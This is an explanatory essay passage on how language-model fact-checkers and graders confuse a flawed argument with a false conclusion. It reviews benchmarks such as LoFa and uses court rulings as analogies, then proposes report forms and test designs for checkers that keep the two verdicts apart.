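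Suppose a fact-checking model is given the claim that a village well contains lead, and its only evidence is that somebody tested the well with out-of-date strips. The correct label is "not enough information". If the model labels the claim "refuted", it has treated a reason to doubt the test (an undercutting objection) as evidence that the well has no lead (a rebutting one).

A single accuracy score hides this mistake. Imagine two checkers that each label 300 claims, 100 of each kind. Both label 90 of the supported claims and 90 of the refuted claims correctly, and call the other 20 "not enough information". They differ only on the 100 claims that the evidence leaves open:

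| | Called supported | Called refuted | Called not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 5 | 35 | 60 |
| Checker B | 35 | 5 | 60 |

Both checkers are right 80% of the time, but 35 of checker A's 125 "refuted" labels (28%) are on claims that the evidence does not count against, compared with 5 of checker B's 95 (about 5%). Checker B instead often makes the opposite error of accepting claims without good support. Separating the labels by kind of claim shows which error a checker tends to make.

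Even then, a checker could label many open claims "refuted" without committing the fallacy fallacy. It might rate the claims improbable on other grounds, or misread an unrelated document. If it gave the same label with no document, the weak evidence could not be the cause.

### Fallacious arguments for false claims

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error, in which a model accepts a conclusion even though the argument for it is bad. They built a benchmark called LoFa from 1,952 factual questions. Each question comes with a false claim and about ten arguments for that claim, one for each of ten fallacies. For example, if the question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, the answer is oxygen, but an argument for silicon might generalise hastily from the fact that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. Language models wrote the arguments,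 using both true and invented facts.

The test has three steps:

1. Ask the question, and end the trial if the model answers wrongly.
2. State the false claim with no argument, and end the trial if the model accepts it.
3. Present fallacious arguments for the claim in up to three rounds, and ask the question again after each.

The score is the share of the remaining trials in which the model has still not given a wrong answer after the third round. Expressing uncertainty counts as resistance. Step 1 removes questions that the model couldn't answer, and step 2 removes those where a bare assertion changes its answer.

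The models were already old by October 2026, since Shen and colleagues tested the commercial ones between May and July 2025. Some averages in the paper don't match the scores they summarise (it gives 59.75% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores on the four sources of questions average 61.8%), so the figures below are averaged directly from the scores on each source:

| Model | All ten fallacies | Most effective fallacy |
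|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | Equivocation, 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | Equivocation, 20% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77% | Equivocation, 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | Appeal to authority, 40% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | Appeal to authority, 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | Appeal to authority, 80% |

Larger Llama models resisted the equivocations better overall, but even the largest accepted most of them. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-70B resisted only 8%.

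It is less clear that the fallacies themselves persuaded the model. Step 2 presents the false claim once, while step 3 may present three arguments that contain invented facts. A model that accepts an invented fact has been misinformed but may not have reasoned badly. LoFa has no arguments that use the same invented facts without the fallacy, so it can't separate the effect of the fallacies from that of the invented facts.

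Shen and colleagues also pair their fallacies only with false claims, so LoFa can't show whether a model commits the fallacy fallacy. A model would score 100% if it always rejected the conclusion of a bad argument, or if it never changed its answer for any reason. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance to most of the fallacies rose by 7 to 13 percentage points on one set of questions. That could mean better judgment or just more suspicion, as with training on the *Bad News* game.

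### Experiments on the error itself

As of October 2026, no published study appears to isolate the fallacy fallacy in language models by comparing how a model judges the same true claim with and without a flawed argument for it.

The collection of 232 fallacies that Hong and colleagues used includes this error, under the name "argument from fallacy". They tested whether a model could recognise a faulty step in someone else's reasoning, so a model could do well on the test and still commit the error itself. They report scores only for broad categories, and GPT-4 was right 85.2% of the time in the category that contains this fallacy and 53 others.

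Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, come closest to separating criticism of an argument from criticism of its conclusion. They gave six models 1,360 problems about cause and effect, where a common mistake is to treat a correlation as if it showed what an intervention would do. When a model got a problem wrong, they either gave it feedback on its answer alone or criticised its reasoning, for example by pointing out a possible common cause it had not considered. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its wrong answers after feedback on the answer alone and 90.5% after criticism of its reasoning. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% and 77.6%.

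These two models changed their conclusions far more often after criticism of the argument than after criticism of the conclusion itself. The other four mostly corrected themselves after either kind of feedback. The answers in this comparison were wrong, so changing them was the right response. Some criticisms also drew on information supplied with the problems, so they may have hinted at the correct answer.

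A model that responds so readily to criticism of its reasoning might also abandon correct answers. In an additional test with only 20 cases per model, Chang and Geng found that GPT-5.2 dropped 20% of its correct answers when they asked "Are you sure?", but none when they criticised its reasoning without suggesting that it had made an error. This is some evidence that GPT-5.2 does not readily commit the fallacy fallacy. But if it abandoned 14% of its correct answers under such criticism, a test of this size would still show none about one time in twenty.

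## Writing and testing a checker that keeps the two verdicts apart

A checker is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that reads an output and reports what is wrong with it. The reviewer in Tanveer's experiment was a checker that could only accept or reject a whole solution. To avoid that limitation, a designer should first give the checker a form with a separate field for each verdict.

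### A report form

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a good test of such a form, a language model's solution to a coin puzzle. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and weighs either more or less than it should. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that is enough to identify it. The model correctly answered 2, but it began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so the second will almost always be heavier, whichever coin is counterfeit. The model took the heavier side as a clue to which coins were suspect and built the rest of its method on that.

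| Field | What the checker writes | Entry for the coin solution |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The exact statement it is judging | The smallest number of weighings that is always enough is 2. |
| Flaw and location | The faulty premise or step, and where it is | First weighing: the sides should weigh 3 g and 8 g, so the result does not show which coin is counterfeit. |
| What depends on the flaw | Other steps, and whether the conclusion is among them | The list of suspects, the second weighing and the answer |
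| Argument verdict | Supports, partly supports or does not support | Does not support |
| Independent support | Evidence that avoids the flaw, and who supplied it | None in the solution. The checker found two weighings that work and a proof that one is not enough. |
| Evidence against the conclusion | Reasons to think it false, apart from the failure of the argument | None |
| Conclusion verdict | True, false or undetermined | True |

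The two weighings that work are the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 gram coin, then the 2 and 3 gram coins against the 5 gram coin. If all four coins were genuine, both weighings would balance. If only the first fails to balance, the 1 gram coin is counterfeit, and if only the second does, the 5 gram coin is. If both fail, the counterfeit is the 2 or the 3 gram coin. The 2 gram coin is on the left both times, so it tips the balance the same way twice, while the 3 gram coin changes sides and tips it in opposite directions. One weighing can't be enough, because it has only three possible results and there are four coins to tell apart.

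A checker that had not found this proof, and had no answer key, should have written "undetermined" in the last field. Two rules help to enforce this. The checker may write "false" only if it has entered some evidence against the conclusion, and "true" only if it has entered some support that survives the flaw. A short program can reject any form that breaks these rules by leaving the field empty. It can't tell whether the checker has merely restated the flaw as evidence against the conclusion, so somebody should read a sample of the "false" verdicts. (As with the false premise about the test strip, a flaw sometimes does count against the conclusion. The checker then has to explain why.)

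The first field matters because "the minimum is 2" is easy to confuse with "this solution shows that the minimum is 2", and here only the former is true. If two checkers haven't agreed on which statement to judge, they could give opposite verdicts on the conclusion and both be right.

A designer can also split the work between two separate requests to the model. In the first, the designer supplies the argument and asks for the argument verdict. In the second, the designer supplies only the conclusion and the available evidence, and asks for the conclusion verdict. Flaws in the argument then can't bias the conclusion verdict, because the second request doesn't include the argument. But that request may also lack good evidence that appears only in the argument, so someone has to extract the surviving premises and add them to it.

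### Two published prompts

Ye and colleagues used a prompt with two separate verdicts to find flawed reasoning behind correct answers. The auditing model writes "yes", "no" or "unclear" for whether the final answer is correct, and records in a separate field whether the reasoning is flawed. It then gives the earliest flawed step, chooses an error type from a list, and explains its judgment. The prompt also states that a solution can be flawed even when its answer is correct.

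Using Claude as the judge, Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 26.28% of the right answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They caution that such an audit is only approximate and can't replace careful human judgment, for instance about how much detail a step needs. Because they already knew the audited solutions had right answers, these results don't show how well a model fills in the answer field.

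Their prompt warns that steps after the first mistake may be unreliable, but it has no field for which ones depend on that mistake. Anna's stray error about the diagonal and the useless first weighing would therefore produce the same entries, although Anna's solution works without the diagonal and the coin solution fails without the weighing. The prompt also has no field for independent support, so a "yes" for the answer could mean that the auditor solved the problem itself or just found the answer plausible.

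In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had judge models give marks instead of verdicts. The models saw a statistics question, a correct solution and a student's solution, and gave the student separate marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. The researchers then combined the marks into one score, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, so the final score doesn't separate correctness from the quality of the argument. A correct but badly argued solution with marks of 5, 2 and 2 scores 3.2, the same as a mostly wrong but well-argued one with marks of 2, 4 and 4.

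The marks may not have been separate to begin with, because asking a judge for three marks doesn't guarantee that it will assess each aspect separately. Nagarkar and colleagues print two examples of a judge's marking, and in both the judge gave the same mark for all three aspects. In one, a gambler with $50 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until he has $200 or nothing. His chance of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 25%. The student reached about 5% by a method that doesn't apply, but the judge gave 3.5 for all three aspects and called the solution mostly correct. Two examples can't show how common this is, and the judges were small models.

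A designer can easily test whether a checker judges the answer and the working separately. The designer gives it some right answers with faulty working, and some wrong answers whose working is good except for a slip in the last line. If the marks for the answer and the working still rise and fall together, both reflect a single judgment.

The wording of the request also matters, because "Find the flaw in this argument" implies that there is one. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, asked models whether a text was logically reasonable or potentially fallacious, to avoid suggesting either answer. They also tried having the models extract the premises and conclusion before deciding whether the conclusion followed. On average, this ranked last of the seven approaches they compared. Their task was to name the type of fallacy, and the models are now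 old, so the result may not carry over to a checker that only has to locate a flaw. It is still a reason to test a more elaborate form against a simple one before adopting it.

### Passing an output on grounds it did not give

The form leaves open whether the coin solution should pass. The solution's answer is right, but the only good reason for it came from the checker. American courts face a similar choice when they review decisions, and they apply one rule to lower courts and another to government agencies.

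The U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937) illustrates the rule for lower courts. Gowran received preferred shares as a dividend and sold them back to the company three months later for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner demanded more tax, at first arguing that the company had redeemed a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that argument but upheld the demand, reasoning that the shares were taxable when Gowran received them. The Supreme Court rejected the Board's reason too, because Congress had exempted stock dividends from tax. It still found that Gowran owed tax on the sale, since the shares had cost him nothing and the full sale price was therefore gain.

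A third argument for taxing Gowran succeeded after two had failed. The court said it was settled that a correct decision must stand "although the lower court relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason", and it applied the same rule to the Board's decisions. Because the successful argument was new, the court also let Gowran ask for a chance to present more facts.

The rule for agencies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission would not let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company, though other holders could. It based this decision on a rule against such purchases by people in positions of trust, which it believed judges had established. The Supreme Court found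 that they had not.

By then the Commission had a better argument, based on its own experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The court agreed that the Commission had broad powers to prevent such abuses. But the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order, so the court refused to uphold the order on that basis and sent the case back.

The two rules differ because of who is entitled to supply the missing reason. An appeal court can correct a lower court's legal reasoning itself, so it would be wasteful to send the case back just for the lower court to reinstate its decision. But an appeal court can't make a finding of fact that only a jury may make, or a policy judgment that Congress has left to an agency.

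Justice Hugo Black, joined by two others, dissented. He thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and that such detailed demands could bog agencies down. "The Court can require the Commission to use more words," he wrote, but he could not see how they would make its purpose any clearer. He turned out to be partly right. The Commission reworked its reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The 1943 ruling had rejected the order without finding that the managers deserved their new shares, and anyone who took it as such a finding would have committed the fallacy fallacy.

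A strict version of the agency rule would send a decision back over any mistake, however trivial. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this problem in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavoured e-cigarettes. As The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) explains, a court may not need to send a decision back if the error had no bearing on it. But showing that the agency would have reached the same result anyway is not always enough. Anna's diagonal had no bearing on her answer, whereas the coin solution based its answer on the faulty weighing, even though that answer can be defended on other grounds.

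The right rule for a checker depends on what people will do with the output. Someone who only wants to know the number of weighings can accept the answer 2 on the checker's proof. A jeweller who wants to find the counterfeit coin can't rely on the output, because the model's method would not find it. The stated reasons also matter to trainers, who don't want to encourage guesses like Chloe's, and to someone refused a loan, who needs to be able to challenge them.

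A designer who wants honest reasoning could put the agency rule into the checker's instructions like this:

1. Fail the output if the reasons it gives do not support its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.
2. Record a mistake that the conclusion does not rely on, but do not fail the output for it.
3. Do not treat a failure under the first rule as evidence that the conclusion is false.

Under these instructions, the coin solution fails, but its conclusion is still marked "true". If the designer follows the rule for lower courts instead, the solution passes, but the form should show that the checker supplied the grounds. Otherwise, the model gets credit for an argument it never made, just as Gemini gave credit to the student with the triangle. Somebody also has to verify the checker's argument, because a checker may be worse at mathematics than the model it is checking, whereas an appeal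 court has authority over the law it applies.

### The cost of rejecting everything flagged

Many systems skip the second verdict and reject any output in which the checker finds a flaw. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and 800 have right answers. The checker flags 200, and 120 of those are right. Flagged outputs are therefore right 60% of the time and the others 85% of the time (680 of 800), so a flag is some evidence that the answer is wrong.

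| What happens to flagged outputs | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Reject them | 680 | 120 | 85% |
| Review them, with no mistakes | 800 | 120 | 87% |
| Review them, judging 90% correctly | 788 | 128 | 86% |

Rejecting the flagged outputs raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, but it discards 120 right answers along with 80 wrong ones. If a rejected output has no value, rejecting them is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true of drug doses, but probably not of crossword suggestions. Reviewing the 200 flagged outputs gives better accuracy than rejecting them and keeps nearly all the right answers, with a fifth of the work of reviewing everything.

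A hospital can discard every flagged dose calculation as a precaution, without believing that each dose was wrong, and commit no fallacy. It would commit the fallacy fallacy if it recorded all 200 answers as false. 60% of those records would be mistaken, and anyone who later used them to train or test another model would be using bad data.

Discarding right answers during training can do little harm. Ye and colleagues sampled more solutions than they needed, scored the steps with a process reward model, and dropped the right answers with the lowest average scores. In a check on their sample, dropping the lower half removed 65.88% of the right answers with flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scores helped only moderately. Given the 26.28% rate of flawed reasoning, about two-thirds of the discarded solutions had no flaw that Claude could find. The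 researchers still had enough solutions to train on, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.9% with ordinary training to 51.7%.

They also tried ranking all the solutions together instead of ranking those with right and wrong answers separately. This did worst of the versions they compared. They think this is because wrong solutions often contain several correct steps, which raise the average score and make it harder to distinguish good working from a right answer.

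### A test with three versions of each claim

A form and a sensible policy for flags don't guarantee that the checker avoids the fallacy fallacy. To find out, a designer can show it the same claims with and without a flawed argument. Suppose there are 200 true claims and 200 false ones. Each comes with a short file of evidence that supports the claim if it is true and counts against it if it is false. The checker judges each claim three times, in separate conversations: with the file alone, with the file and a good argument for the claim, and with the file and a flawed argument for it. It can answer "true", "false" or "undetermined". These results are invented:

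| | No argument | Good argument | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims judged false (of 200) | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| False claims judged false (of 200) | 150 | 138 | 174 |
| False claims judged true (of 200) | 16 | 30 | 9 |

The flawed arguments raised the number of true claims judged false from 10 to 34, an increase of 12 percentage points. The evidence in the file was the same each time and still supported the claims, so the checker's verdicts should not have changed.

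The no-argument condition provides a baseline. The checker makes 34 mistakes when given flawed arguments, but it makes 10 with no argument at all, so the effect of the flawed arguments is 24 claims. Comparing flawed arguments with good ones would overstate the effect at 30 claims, because a good argument leads the checker to accept a few true claims it would otherwise get wrong. The checker should lose that benefit when the argument is flawed. It commits the fallacy fallacy only when it does worse with a flawed argument than with no argument.

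The good arguments have a different use. If they had also raised the number of true claims judged false, the checker would be suspicious of any attempt to persuade it, whether or not the argument contained a flaw. (A false claim can't have a sound argument. The designer can use one that cites real evidence that the rest of the file outweighs, such as a properly conducted test that happened to give a false alarm.)

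Because the same claims appear in each condition, the analysis should follow individual claims. Suppose 28 true claims changed to "false" when the checker saw the flawed argument, and 4 that it had judged false changed back. Call these numbers *b* and *c*, and let *n* be the number of claims. Then

rise = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 24/200 = 12 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(32 − 2.88) / 200 = 2.7 points.

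The 95% confidence interval is the rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 17 points. If flawed arguments made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would occur about once in 50,000 tests. The designer has to keep the verdict on every claim to do this calculation, because the totals of 10 and 34 could come from as few as 24 changes or as many as 44.

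With only 50 claims and the same rates of change, the interval would be about 11 points either side and would barely exclude zero. Writing four flawed arguments for each of the 50 claims doesn't solve this, because the checker may treat all four the same way. Models also vary from one run to the next, so it is worth running the no-argument condition twice to see how many verdicts change for that reason alone.

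The test includes false claims to detect a checker that has simply become more negative. In the table, the flawed arguments produced 24 more "false" verdicts on the true claims and 24 more on the false claims. The checker became more likely to answer "false" but no better at telling true claims from false ones, as with the players of *Bad News*. If the rise had appeared only on the false claims, the flawed arguments might have prompted the checker to look more closely at the evidence, which would be an improvement. The false claims also expose a checker that calls everything true, which would score perfectly on the true claims.

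The designer should also look at the argument verdicts. If the checker missed the flaw in some of the 28 arguments, it can't have rejected their conclusions because of it. An advocate's poor argument can also be a sign that no better one exists, as it was in Barnett and colleagues' game with the sticks. The instructions should therefore explain that the arguments were assigned without regard to whether the claims were true. Otherwise, the checker could defend some of its changes as reasonable.

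### Checking that the flaws are real

If some of the "flawed" arguments are good, the test marks a checker wrong for judging them correctly. It could also count a misdiagnosed fallacy as a successful detection. People often disagree about fallacies. *MAFALDA* reviews earlier projects in which annotators labelled them, and one had agreement scores between 0.46 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In another, agreement on where propaganda techniques occurred was only 0.26 until the annotators discussed their differences, which raised it to 0.60.

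Annotators disagree partly because they know different things. One reader may see "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a sensible warning, while another, who knows that the disease does not spread through contaminated surfaces, may call it an appeal to fear. *MAFALDA* therefore accepts several labels for the same passage, including "no fallacy". That is a fair way to score a program that detects fallacies, but the designer of a test for the fallacy fallacy should leave out every argument that a competent reader could defend.

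Language models can't settle the matter alone. Pan and colleagues scored models out of 100 on naming fallacies. GPT-4's best score was 79.9 on short answers from a game about fallacies, but 25.2 on news and social media posts about COVID-19. Newer models are probably better, but the gap suggests that a model's success on tidy examples doesn't reliably predict its success on real ones.

It is safer to use flaws that someone can verify without relying on taste. To show that a form is invalid, the designer can write a second argument with the same form, true premises and a false conclusion, like the one about lizards. She can check a calculation by redoing it. To show that a premise is false, she can point to the line in the evidence file that contradicts it, after making sure that the premise's falsity is not itself evidence against the claim. Two people should then review each argument without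 knowing whether its conclusion is true. If the subject matter makes that obvious, the designer can replace the key terms with letters so that a believable conclusion doesn't sway the reviewers.

### Claims that the checker already knows

A model trained on thousands of statements that whales are mammals will probably still judge the claim true, however bad the argument for it. Including such familiar claims in the test makes the average effect look smaller. Suppose 120 of the 200 true claims were so familiar that the checker's verdict on them never changed. All 24 extra "false" verdicts would then come from the other 80 claims, a rise of 30 points on those claims compared with 12 points overall. A designer who tested only famous facts might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the checker was safe to use on unfamiliar material.

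Known claims also distort the argument verdict. If a checker can already identify a conclusion as true, the content effect may cause it to miss a flaw in the argument, and it then can't wrongly reject the conclusion because of that flaw.

Invented claims avoid both problems. The model can't have read anything about the water in a village that doesn't exist, so it has to rely on the evidence file. The designer can also add claims that the file leaves open, for which the correct verdict is "undetermined" whether the model is given no argument or a flawed one. But a deployed checker will also be used on familiar claims, so it's best to test it on both invented and familiar claims and report the results separately.

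### Misleading results and bad remedies

The test would have been much harder to interpret if the checker could answer only "true" or "false". Suppose it would have called 20 of the 28 changed claims "undetermined" if it had that option. With only two labels, it would call those 20 "false" too, and all 28 would look like the fallacy fallacy. The 20 would still be mistakes, because the file supports those claims. But in those cases the checker would have discarded the independent support along with the flawed argument, without treating the flaw as evidence that the claim was false. The remedy for these mistakes is to make the checker reassess the remaining evidence.

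A single accuracy score can hide this problem, as it did for the two fact-checkers. The 24 extra "false" verdicts on true claims and the 24 on false claims could cancel out, so the designer would see no effect of flawed arguments on accuracy.

A checker may also react to a clumsy edit rather than to the flaw it introduces. If someone makes the flawed version by pasting an odd sentence into a good argument, the checker may treat that sentence as a sign of tampering. The two versions should have the same author, style and length. As a control, the author can write a third version that changes the same sentence without making it wrong. If this version also gets more "false" verdicts than the original, the editing itself caused at least part of the increase.

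A designer who tests a remedy for the fallacy fallacy only on true claims can miss that it has made the checker too ready to accept false ones. Suppose she tries the obvious remedy and adds a line to the checker's instructions, such as "A bad argument can have a true conclusion." The number of true claims that the checker judges false after a flawed argument falls from 34 to 12, almost back to where it started. But on the same test, the number of false claims it judges true rises from 9 to 45, so its total mistakes increase from 43 to 57.

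An instruction that covers both errors is more likely to work: "A flaw in an argument does not show whether its conclusion is true or false. Set the flawed part aside and judge the conclusion on the remaining evidence." The designer still needs to test whether it helps a particular model, using claims that were not used to choose the wording.
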